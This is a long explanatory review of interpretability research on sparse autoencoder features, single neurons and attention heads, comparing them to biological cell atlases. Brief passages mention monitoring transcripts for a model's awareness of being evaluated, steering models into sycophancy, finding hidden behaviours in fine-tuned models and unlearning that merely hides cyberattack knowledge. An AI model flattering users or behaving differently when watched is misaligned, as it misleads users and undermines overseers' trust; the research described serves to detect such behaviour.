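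*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the task of identifying a word's first letter. Feature 6510 in a Gemma Scope SAE fires on words that begin with S and looks like a reliable detector of them, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

The direction of feature 1085 includes a component for the initial S. This component is about a fifth as large as in feature 6510, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies about the same amount of information. Ablating feature 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but ablation had no significant effect when the team removed the S component from the feature beforehand. The team calls this absorption because the specific feature does part of what the general one would otherwise do.

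The cause is the same as for "blue square". The word "short" always begins with S, so using one feature for both facts incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two. In a toy test with four known concepts, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the second concept occurred only with the first, the SAE learned a feature for "the first concept, except when the second is present".

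Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Ordinary splitting is less of a problem. One SAE had separate features for lower-case and upper-case L, and a researcher who finds both can use them together. Absorption is easy to overlook because a feature's strongest examples all fit its label. It is as if a mouse line labelled nearly all VIP cells but left out a few for no visible reason. Absorption could be serious in a feature meant to detect deception, since nobody would know which cases it missed.

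### Concepts that form a curve

SAEs also rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to separate directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for these concepts lay on curved shapes, and the days of the week formed a loop. Moving the activations gradually along a curve changed the model's answers smoothly, so the curves affect behaviour.

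The SAE features covered the curves piece by piece, although an SAE could in principle describe a whole curve with a small, fixed group of features. Each feature fired along a limited stretch that overlapped with those of its neighbours, much as neurons in visual cortex each prefer a certain range of stripe angles. Among calendar years, some features responded to a particular final digit and so fired at every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. On average, rebuilding a curve took far more features than the number of dimensions it occupies.

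This could explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Two SAEs can cut a loop at different points without either being wrong, just as biologists can divide a gradient of interneurons in different places. The explanation also fits the finding that unstable features cover the same region in every run. It less clearly explains the many unstable features for word fragments and punctuation, which don't seem to vary continuously.

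Bhalla and colleagues recommend treating groups of features as the unit of analysis. They grouped features that tend to fire together or exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each one fires. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They regard this grouping as a workaround until someone designs a method that looks for curves directly.

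### One dictionary for several models

To get features that correspond across models, researchers can train a single dictionary on several models at once.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three image models that had learned in quite different ways. At each training step, the method picks one model i at random and encodes its activations into a shared list of features Zᵢ. It then uses that list to rebuild the activations of all the models, and minimises

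Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖

where Aⱼ holds the activations of model j and Dⱼ its own set of feature directions. The shared features ranged from colours and basic shapes to parts of objects and whole groups of them. Features that were common to all three models also tended to be more important to them.

A crosscoder applies a similar idea to language models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have different designs and come from different companies. Each of the crosscoder's 131,072 features can have one direction in Llama and another in Qwen.

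They tested the correspondence with a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama sycophantic, meaning that it flatters the user. To translate this direction, they took the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the closer ones. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. This is better evidence than matching activations would be, since the crosscoder learned the correspondence without any information about sycophantic behaviour.

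However, a crosscoder trained jointly on two models tends to find shared features and neglect the differences, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error for both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model alone. Their version found a feature in Qwen that controls alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. On artificial data, it recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually also produced more false positives.

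Schlegel and colleagues also made recurrence across brains part of their definition of a fly cell type, but anyone can look for those types in another fly. A crosscoder covers only the models it was trained on and must be retrained to include another.

### What researchers do with features

Features are already useful for studying how a single model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They extracted features with a transcoder, a variant of the SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, and graphed how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".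 The model had evidently worked out the state as an intermediate step, although it never wrote "Texas".

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company uses features in safety work. Researchers start with a transcript in which a model behaves in a worrying way and look for important active features, such as those representing distress or the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. They can then monitor other transcripts for the same features or trace what activates them.

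An SAE lists active features for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. To reduce this volume, the company's researchers tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation before applying an SAE. In one test, a model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature from the averaged residual stream concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

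A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But they were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74 per cent correct against 95 per cent for ordinary features, which often contain specific phrases.

### The unsettled choice of units

Sharkey and colleagues treat the division of networks into units as a central unsolved problem, even after years of work on SAEs. One difficulty is that the features don't capture all of a network's activity. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the missing activity can be predicted from the original activations, so it isn't just noise. Adding more features reduces the error, but in the extreme case, a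 dictionary with a separate feature for each piece of data would explain nothing.

The text used to train an SAE also affects which features it finds. SAEs trained on conversations have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text usually lack. Cell atlases can have gaps too, but biologists can see Purkinje cells under a microscope even if few survive preparation for sequencing. Nobody has a comparable way to list the features an SAE has missed.

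Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only activations. It would not explain the weights that turn one set of activations into the next, or the relations between features, such as the loop formed by the days of the week.

Researchers also lack a satisfactory definition of a feature, so they can't say whether a dictionary of 768 features or one of 98,304 is closer to the truth. Biologists also argue about the definition of a cell type, but they can check a cluster of cells against the cells' location, shape and ancestry. An SAE feature has no ancestry or shape, so researchers have to rely mainly on whether it recurs and what happens when they change it.

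## Single neurons as ready-made units

Researchers turned to learned features because most neurons seemed impossible to describe. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". They scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how easily a person could interpret them. The median score was 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. In the same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of a GPT-2 model, and it succeeded for only about 1.7 per cent of them.

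In 2026 several teams returned to studying single neurons and found them much easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. If they are right, researchers can study a model without first training a dictionary. This would avoid the problems of absorbed features, features that vary with the training seed, and activity that the dictionary fails to capture.

### Was the early evidence misread?

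Cammarata started the OpenAI project and helped produce some of the best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks this was a mistake, because no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

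Another famous neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Two reinterpreted examples are too few to show how common real mixtures are, so Cammarata also retrained the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added ordinary design improvements, developed since then to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

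He then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range, which is a more direct test of superposition. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the smallest networks should mix them the most. Instead, the neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

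These experiments are good evidence that the mixtures in InceptionV1 came mainly from its design. They are weaker evidence about language models, which handle far more varied material than an image classifier does. Calling a neuron "easy to interpret" is also a judgement, and someone who expects the images that excite a neuron to share a theme may find one too readily.

### A circuit of about 200 neurons

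Arora and colleagues avoided that kind of judgement by asking how many neurons a model needs for a particular task. They had Llama-3.1-8B choose verbs that agree with their subjects. After "The parents", the correct verb is "are" rather than "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it is "does" rather than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. For each of four sentence patterns, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to select a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

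They measured the model's preference m as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. They then calculated

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(model) − m(none)]

where m(circuit) is the preference when every neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and m(none) is the preference when all the neurons are. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the neurons inside the circuit and leaves the others alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

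For example, suppose the whole model scores the correct verb 4 points higher than the incorrect one, and the difference falls to 0 when all its neurons are fixed. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If fixing only the circuit's neurons leaves a difference of 0.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

Earlier studies found that circuits of SAE features were much smaller than circuits of "neurons". But these studies used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, which aren't a privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block instead, the neuron circuits became about 100 times smaller.

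Replacing integrated gradients, the usual method of scoring neurons, with RelP closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between two versions of a prompt. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants for a given prompt, which makes the model linear, so it needs only one gradient calculation. Each neuron's score is its change in activation multiplied by this gradient. Where the model multiplies two quantities together, as Llama's neurons do, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the same contribution twice.

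With RelP, about 200 of Llama's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same performance, even though the team let them include activity the SAE failed to reconstruct. Neuron circuits were also much smaller than the alternatives when the team selected them without paired sentences, which is closer to ordinary use because researchers often have no matching second prompt.

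These results show that neurons match SAE features on one measure, circuit size, but not that the 200 neurons are easy to describe.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin again

To test whether neurons in a circuit are also interpretable, Arora and colleagues repeated the state-capital experiment that Anthropic had run on Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is.

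For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed a threshold for influence on the answer. The team chose 23 of these that had particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories in the earlier study:

- capitals in general
- states in general
- Dallas
- Texas
- saying the name of a capital
- saying "Austin"

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. The multiplication changed the model's first choice of answer for five of the six groups, all but the one for states in general.

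A single neuron could also have a large effect. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 fires on the word "is" in text about state capitals. The team could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital for most of the 50 questions by changing only this neuron's activation.

A different model, studied with different units, showed the same intermediate steps, which is encouraging. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. They also excluded 12 neurons from all the circuits. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

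### How many neurons does each token need?

An agreement task may need only 200 neurons, but a model does many other things at the same time. Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs to keep its predictions accurate in general. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent when they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts.

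Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top 3 per cent or the bottom 3 per cent of its range of values. Researchers can therefore ignore most weak activations, which are often the hardest to explain. A neuron that responds strongly to one subject may also respond faintly to dozens of others.

inneratom-ai objected that this figure comes from one model and leaves out part of it. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, but the model still needs 12 per cent of them to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss.

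The reply also repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
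|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both sides can be right, because the share measures how selective neurons are and the number measures how much there is to read. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. For a specific question, such as why the model chose "are", researchers can use attribution to find the few hundred relevant neurons. The full 286,000 matter more to anyone who wants to be sure they haven't missed something.

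The same reply raises a separate doubt about mixture-of-experts models. A neuron inside an expert receives only the tokens the router sends to that expert, and it looks selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. If the router sends mostly numbers, every neuron in the expert will appear to specialise in numbers.

To check for this, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting. Nobody has yet reported this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The choice of expert in that model depends much less on the token itself, so more of the selectivity may come from the neurons themselves.

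### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates that 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. A neuron with a different job at each pole therefore counts as two poles with one job each, though earlier researchers might have called it polysemantic. Counting poles separately is reasonable for a model like Qwen, because the two signs push its output in opposite directions, but it makes the figure hard to compare with earlier ones.

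The percentages also depend on how strictly researchers define one job and how many weak activations they include. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata would count these as parts of one job. An automated tool listed some apparently unrelated jobs for this neuron. The tool considered only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear.

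He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role expands in small steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis would allow such arbitrary combinations, but here each step has a reason that researchers can find by following the neuron through training.

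Tigges and colleagues classify a neuron's activity by the circuit it takes part in rather than by the topic of the text. They trace which earlier neurons make it fire and which later ones use its output, then group similar cases into modes. Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. Some are polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

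Shone and Dunlap look only at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron's output vector w is fixed, so if it pointed partly towards "John" and partly towards "Canada", the neuron would promote both every time it fired. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

They read these vectors with the J-lens, a technique from Anthropic. Multiplying w by the output vocabulary shows only w's direct effect on each token's score. The J-lens also includes effects that pass through later layers. It measures how small changes at one layer affect the output, then averages the result over many positions in text. Anthropic notes that some positions give very noisy results that corrupt the average, so a readout can be wrong for an individual neuron.

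The 1 per cent figure is compatible with a good deal of polysemanticity in the older sense, because a neuron such as 2760 can promote the same word in response to unrelated texts. A neuron's output may be more useful for predicting what a model is about to do, but researchers also need the inputs to find out what the model has detected.

### Why neurons might be clean when the residual stream isn't

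Few neurons are mixtures, even if networks need to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the compression happens in the residual stream. The stream has to carry information for every layer, so it needs compression more than the neurons do. If the neurons were compressed as well, the concepts would interfere with one another and create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved.

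Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, that divides a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP blocks, which suggests that components did not have to share neurons.

This explanation would leave a role for dictionary learning. Neurons account for only part of what is in the residual stream, since attention heads also write to it. A researcher might therefore use neurons to study what an MLP block computes and learned features to study what the stream contains at a given point.

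Shone and Dunlap offer some support for treating the stream as a space that all layers use in much the same way. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Researchers can therefore compare a neuron in an early layer with one in a late layer without first translating between them.

### Can a description predict what a neuron will do?

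A description is more useful if it helps predict a neuron's behaviour on new text. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested how much the descriptions helped a separate model predict the neurons' behaviour.

The model could tell a passage in which a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. Given the description "Colorado", the model could rule out a cake recipe, but it might not be able to tell whether the neuron also fires for Utah. Even an accurate model can also raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the model is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds of passage, the model would wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it flagged correctly.

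The other two tests were harder. In one, the team ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that the model had estimated token by token from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair. In the other, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The second result is better evidence that the description is accurate, because the researchers couldn't have obtained it by summarising existing examples.

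testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents lie behind these results. Researchers want to understand models partly so that they can anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be much less so elsewhere. The post suggests testing:

- patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself
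- strings of random words
- tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards

The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells researchers more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. It reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that neurons fail on such text. The same gap affects SAEs, which can miss features that are rare in their training text.

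*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* cites other critics who thought Cammarata had claimed too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University described his essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits of Qwen3-32B preliminary. Hilton could be right even if the 90 per cent figure is correct, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of knowing how neurons work together.

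Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can follow how the model recalls it, but no single neuron stores the fact.

### What neurons can already do

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on models with public weights. They selected neurons by their descriptions, the text that activates them, and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples.

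The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models.

Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped them see how the methods hid it. These practical results don't depend on what percentage of neurons have exactly one job.

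### An atlas of one individual

Goodfire has published an online atlas of neurons to accompany the study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Researchers can look up a neuron's description before starting an experiment, and they can target that neuron exactly. Earlier work on language models mostly lacked such a set of ready-made parts with descriptions. The atlas could serve many of the purposes of a cell atlas for anyone who works on that model or on models fine-tuned from it.

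But an entry in a neuron atlas describes one part of one trained network, unlike an entry in the mouse atlas, which refers to cells that other mice also have. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that only 1 to 5 per cent of GPT-2 neurons had close counterparts in models trained from different random seeds. That share might be higher in current models if their neurons are more readable, but having many readable neurons doesn't guarantee it.

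One of Cammarata's image networks has a single neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one has several neurons for specific cars. All of these neurons are easy to describe, but the smaller network's car neuron has no one-to-one counterpart in the larger network. Two networks of the same size could also divide cars differently, for instance one by shape and the other by viewing angle.

A description such as "Colorado" therefore helps researchers search a newly trained model. They can run text about Colorado through the model and look for neurons that respond, which is much faster than searching without a description. They may find one such neuron, several or none, and they will have to repeat the experiments to learn whether any of them has the same function as the original.

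## Classes of attention heads and how they form during training

Researchers have had more success finding attention heads that recur across models than neurons that do. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, and one class, the induction head, has appeared in models of many sizes. Some researchers have followed heads through training to see whether a head's history helps identify it, as ancestry helps identify a fly neuron.

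### How an induction head copies a pattern

An induction head, which helps to continue repeated sequences, works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. The two heads predict B in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at B then includes the information that A came just before.
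2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final A attends to the position that follows an earlier A, which is B.
3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises B's score as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time, and its output must raise that token's score.

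The attention half of this test gives each head a score. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses a simple version for a task in which the model must copy the correct label from examples in its prompt. The score is the head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. For example, a head with 0.9 of its attention on the correct label and 0.05 on the incorrect one has a score of 0.85.

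Olsson's group had earlier detected induction heads from the weights alone, using eigenvalues. That analysis becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP blocks, so they instead defined the class by behaviour. The behavioural test is easy to run on any model, but it doesn't identify heads by their weights.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage and its loss on the 500th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and it ended up similar in models of different sizes. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

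Induction heads formed in the same period. The models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the name recurs, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Induction heads and in-context learning could emerge at the same time because of a common cause, so the team also intervened on the models. One-layer models normally don't form induction heads, which depend on a head in an earlier layer, and they develop little in-context learning. When the team let each head blend a token's key (the vector that other tokens' queries are compared with) with the previous token's key, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For the largest models, the team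 had only correlations, from as few as 15 snapshots of training.

The window in which induction heads form is probably not a fixed developmental stage. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple that time.

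### Other classes and the tests that define them

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, classified all 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with no MLP blocks. A "multigram" in the table is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Attends strongly and systematically to the token before the current one |
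| Current-token head | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction head | Attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one |
| Bracket-matching head | Ablation mainly harms the prediction of closing brackets and similar pairs |
| Other multigram head | Ablation mainly harms the prediction of memorised phrases |

A program can find previous-token and current-token heads by checking which positions they attend to, without measuring how they affect the output. These two classes come closest to passing the readability test. Bracket-matching heads take much more work to identify. The team ablated each head, collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and checked whether the next token closed a pair opened earlier, counting "neither … nor" as a pair. This was true of 98 per cent of the predictions for one head, but only 43 and 23 per cent for two others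 that the team put in the same class.

Larger models have other specialised heads. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes BERT heads that follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object, with more than 75 per cent accuracy. Finding these heads requires knowing the grammar of the test sentences.

### Measuring how a head develops

Wang and colleagues wanted to follow heads through training without inspecting each one by hand. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a set of weights. Let V(t) be the volume of all nearby weight settings that raise the loss by less than t. For very small t, the coefficient is

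λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

If a weight w raises the loss by w², its allowed settings lie between −√t and √t. Halving t divides this range by √2, so λ is ½. Two such independent weights give λ = 1. But if two weights u and v raise the loss by (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so λ for the pair is only ½.

The refined version varies one head's weights and holds the rest of the network fixed. Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a transformer, so an algorithm makes many random changes to the head's weights, favouring those that keep the loss low, and averages the rise in loss. The team trusts the ranking of heads more than the exact values.

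The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first, then separated. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape and size largely recovered the classes in the table. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more phrases ended with higher coefficients, while induction and bracket-matching heads ended with lower ones. This makes sense if a general rule takes less information to store than a long list of phrases.

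The grouping is partly subjective, because each layer has only eight curves and the team chose the number of groups by eye. The team also applied the groups to three more networks with different random seeds, which is a better test. The groups mostly fitted, although one previous-token head was grouped with the current-token heads and one current-token head did not stand out.

The method can also distinguish heads within a class. The first network's two induction heads had nearly the same final coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Ablating that head mainly harmed performance on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. This head also formed several thousand training steps after the other.

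### Do the same heads appear at the same depth?

The table lists the classified heads in the four networks. The number before the colon is the layer and the number after it is the head, both counted from zero.

| Seed | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

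Each class stays in one layer, but the indices of its heads change, and sometimes so does the number of heads. Induction heads could not have formed in any other layer of these networks, because they need a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied deeper networks, training 26 designs with up to 12 layers. They used 50 seeds for most designs and five for the deepest. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another network. Attention patterns are easier to compare than weights because their rows and columns stand for the same tokens in every network.

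In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. When the team allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched one at the same depth, but heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer. This suggests that a head's depth helps locate its counterpart. It doesn't directly show that a named class, such as induction heads, stays at the same depth, because the team matched heads without classifying them.

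The similarity scores also need a baseline. In a three-token prompt, a head at the first token can attend only to that token. The attention patterns of a previous-token head and a current-token head therefore match in one row out of three, giving a cosine similarity of 0.33 even though the heads do different things. With 50 tokens it would be 0.02. Bali and colleagues found that similarity between seeds fell as prompts became longer, and this shrinking baseline could account for some of the fall. Heads in early and late layers also resembled others in their own layer, which makes a good match easier to find there.

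Landmarks would be most useful in the middle layers. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) followed heads in three layers of Pythia-1.4B and found that those in the middle layer specialised fastest. Bali and colleagues' results suggest that middle-layer heads are the hardest to find again in another network. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that handles the penalty on large weights differently from Adam, made heads in the deeper networks more consistent and barely affected performance.

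### The "embryology" of a language model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, drew pictures of the same small transformer at several stages of training. They used a measure called susceptibility, which links a head to a particular token in a particular context:

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

An algorithm makes many small changes to the weights, and Cov is the covariance across those changes. Suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 1 and 2 units, and the loss on one token exceeds the overall loss by 0, 2 and 4 units. The covariance is 10/3 − 1 × 2 = 1.33, so χ is −1.33. A negative value means damaging the head worsens the prediction of this token more than most, which suggests the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests the head makes the token harder to predict.

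The network has 16 heads, so each token in context has a list of 16 susceptibilities. The team calculated these lists for 260,000 tokens and used UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to place tokens with similar lists close together. They compare the tokens to cells and the lists to gene activity. Each point in the plot is a token in context, not a head, so the "body plan" maps how the network handles different kinds of text.

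The result looks like a long, thin animal. About 95 per cent of the variation lies along its length, from tokens that most heads promote to tokens that most heads suppress. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed, the body thickened as repeated sequences separated from word endings. A "spacing fin" of spaces that follow other spaces also developed. Tokens further out along the fin have more spaces before them, so the network may count spaces, but the team doesn't know how.

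UMAP can create false clusters, so the researchers ignored patterns that disappeared when they changed its settings. But this model's vocabulary, which produces many separate space tokens, may explain the fin's size.

All four seeds produced a similar body, with the same kinds of token in similar places and a spacing fin, though the fin broke away from the body and later rejoined it in only some of them. These similarities are good evidence that the networks divide text in similar ways. But the heads responsible differ between networks, so an experimenter can't use the picture to choose which head to switch off.

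Susceptibilities can also identify candidate heads directly. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the measure and applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. In all four seeds, the second component had high weights on the previous-token and current-token heads in the first layer and on the induction heads in the second. The method doesn't need a test designed for induction, but it still relies on how heads affect predictions.

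### Larger models

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters of tokens. An asterisk used for multiplication fell into different clusters from one used for formatting. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but they do not provide classes of heads.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) test training history more directly in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to identify 26 heads and MLP blocks that help Pythia-1B close brackets. They separately measured, at 154 points in training, how steeply the loss rises when the weights of each of the model's 144 heads and MLP blocks change.

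The median correlation between changes in a component's steepness and changes in the effect of ablating it was 0.51. Replacing that component's ablation effect with the typical effect across the model gave almost as high a correlation, 0.50. The steepness curves of pairs of components had a median correlation of 0.91, so most of each curve reflects a trend shared by the whole model. Steepness is a different measure from the refined coefficient, but these results give some reason to doubt that curves will sort the heads of large models as neatly as they sorted 16 heads.

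Ji and colleagues also found that, in Pythia-1B, the standard algorithm for estimating the coefficient moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the region around the trained weights. Estimates from a method that stayed close to those weights ranked components much as ablation did on artificial bracket sequences (a correlation of 0.64), but not on natural text containing brackets (0.16).

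### Why a head's history is not a lineage

Attention heads have no counterpart to the gene activity that a fly neuron inherits from its stem cell, so no inherited programme assigns a role to a particular head. Like artificial neurons, heads start with random weights, which gradient descent adjusts to fit the training data. If similar classes form with every random seed, it is because the architecture and the data favour the same solutions.

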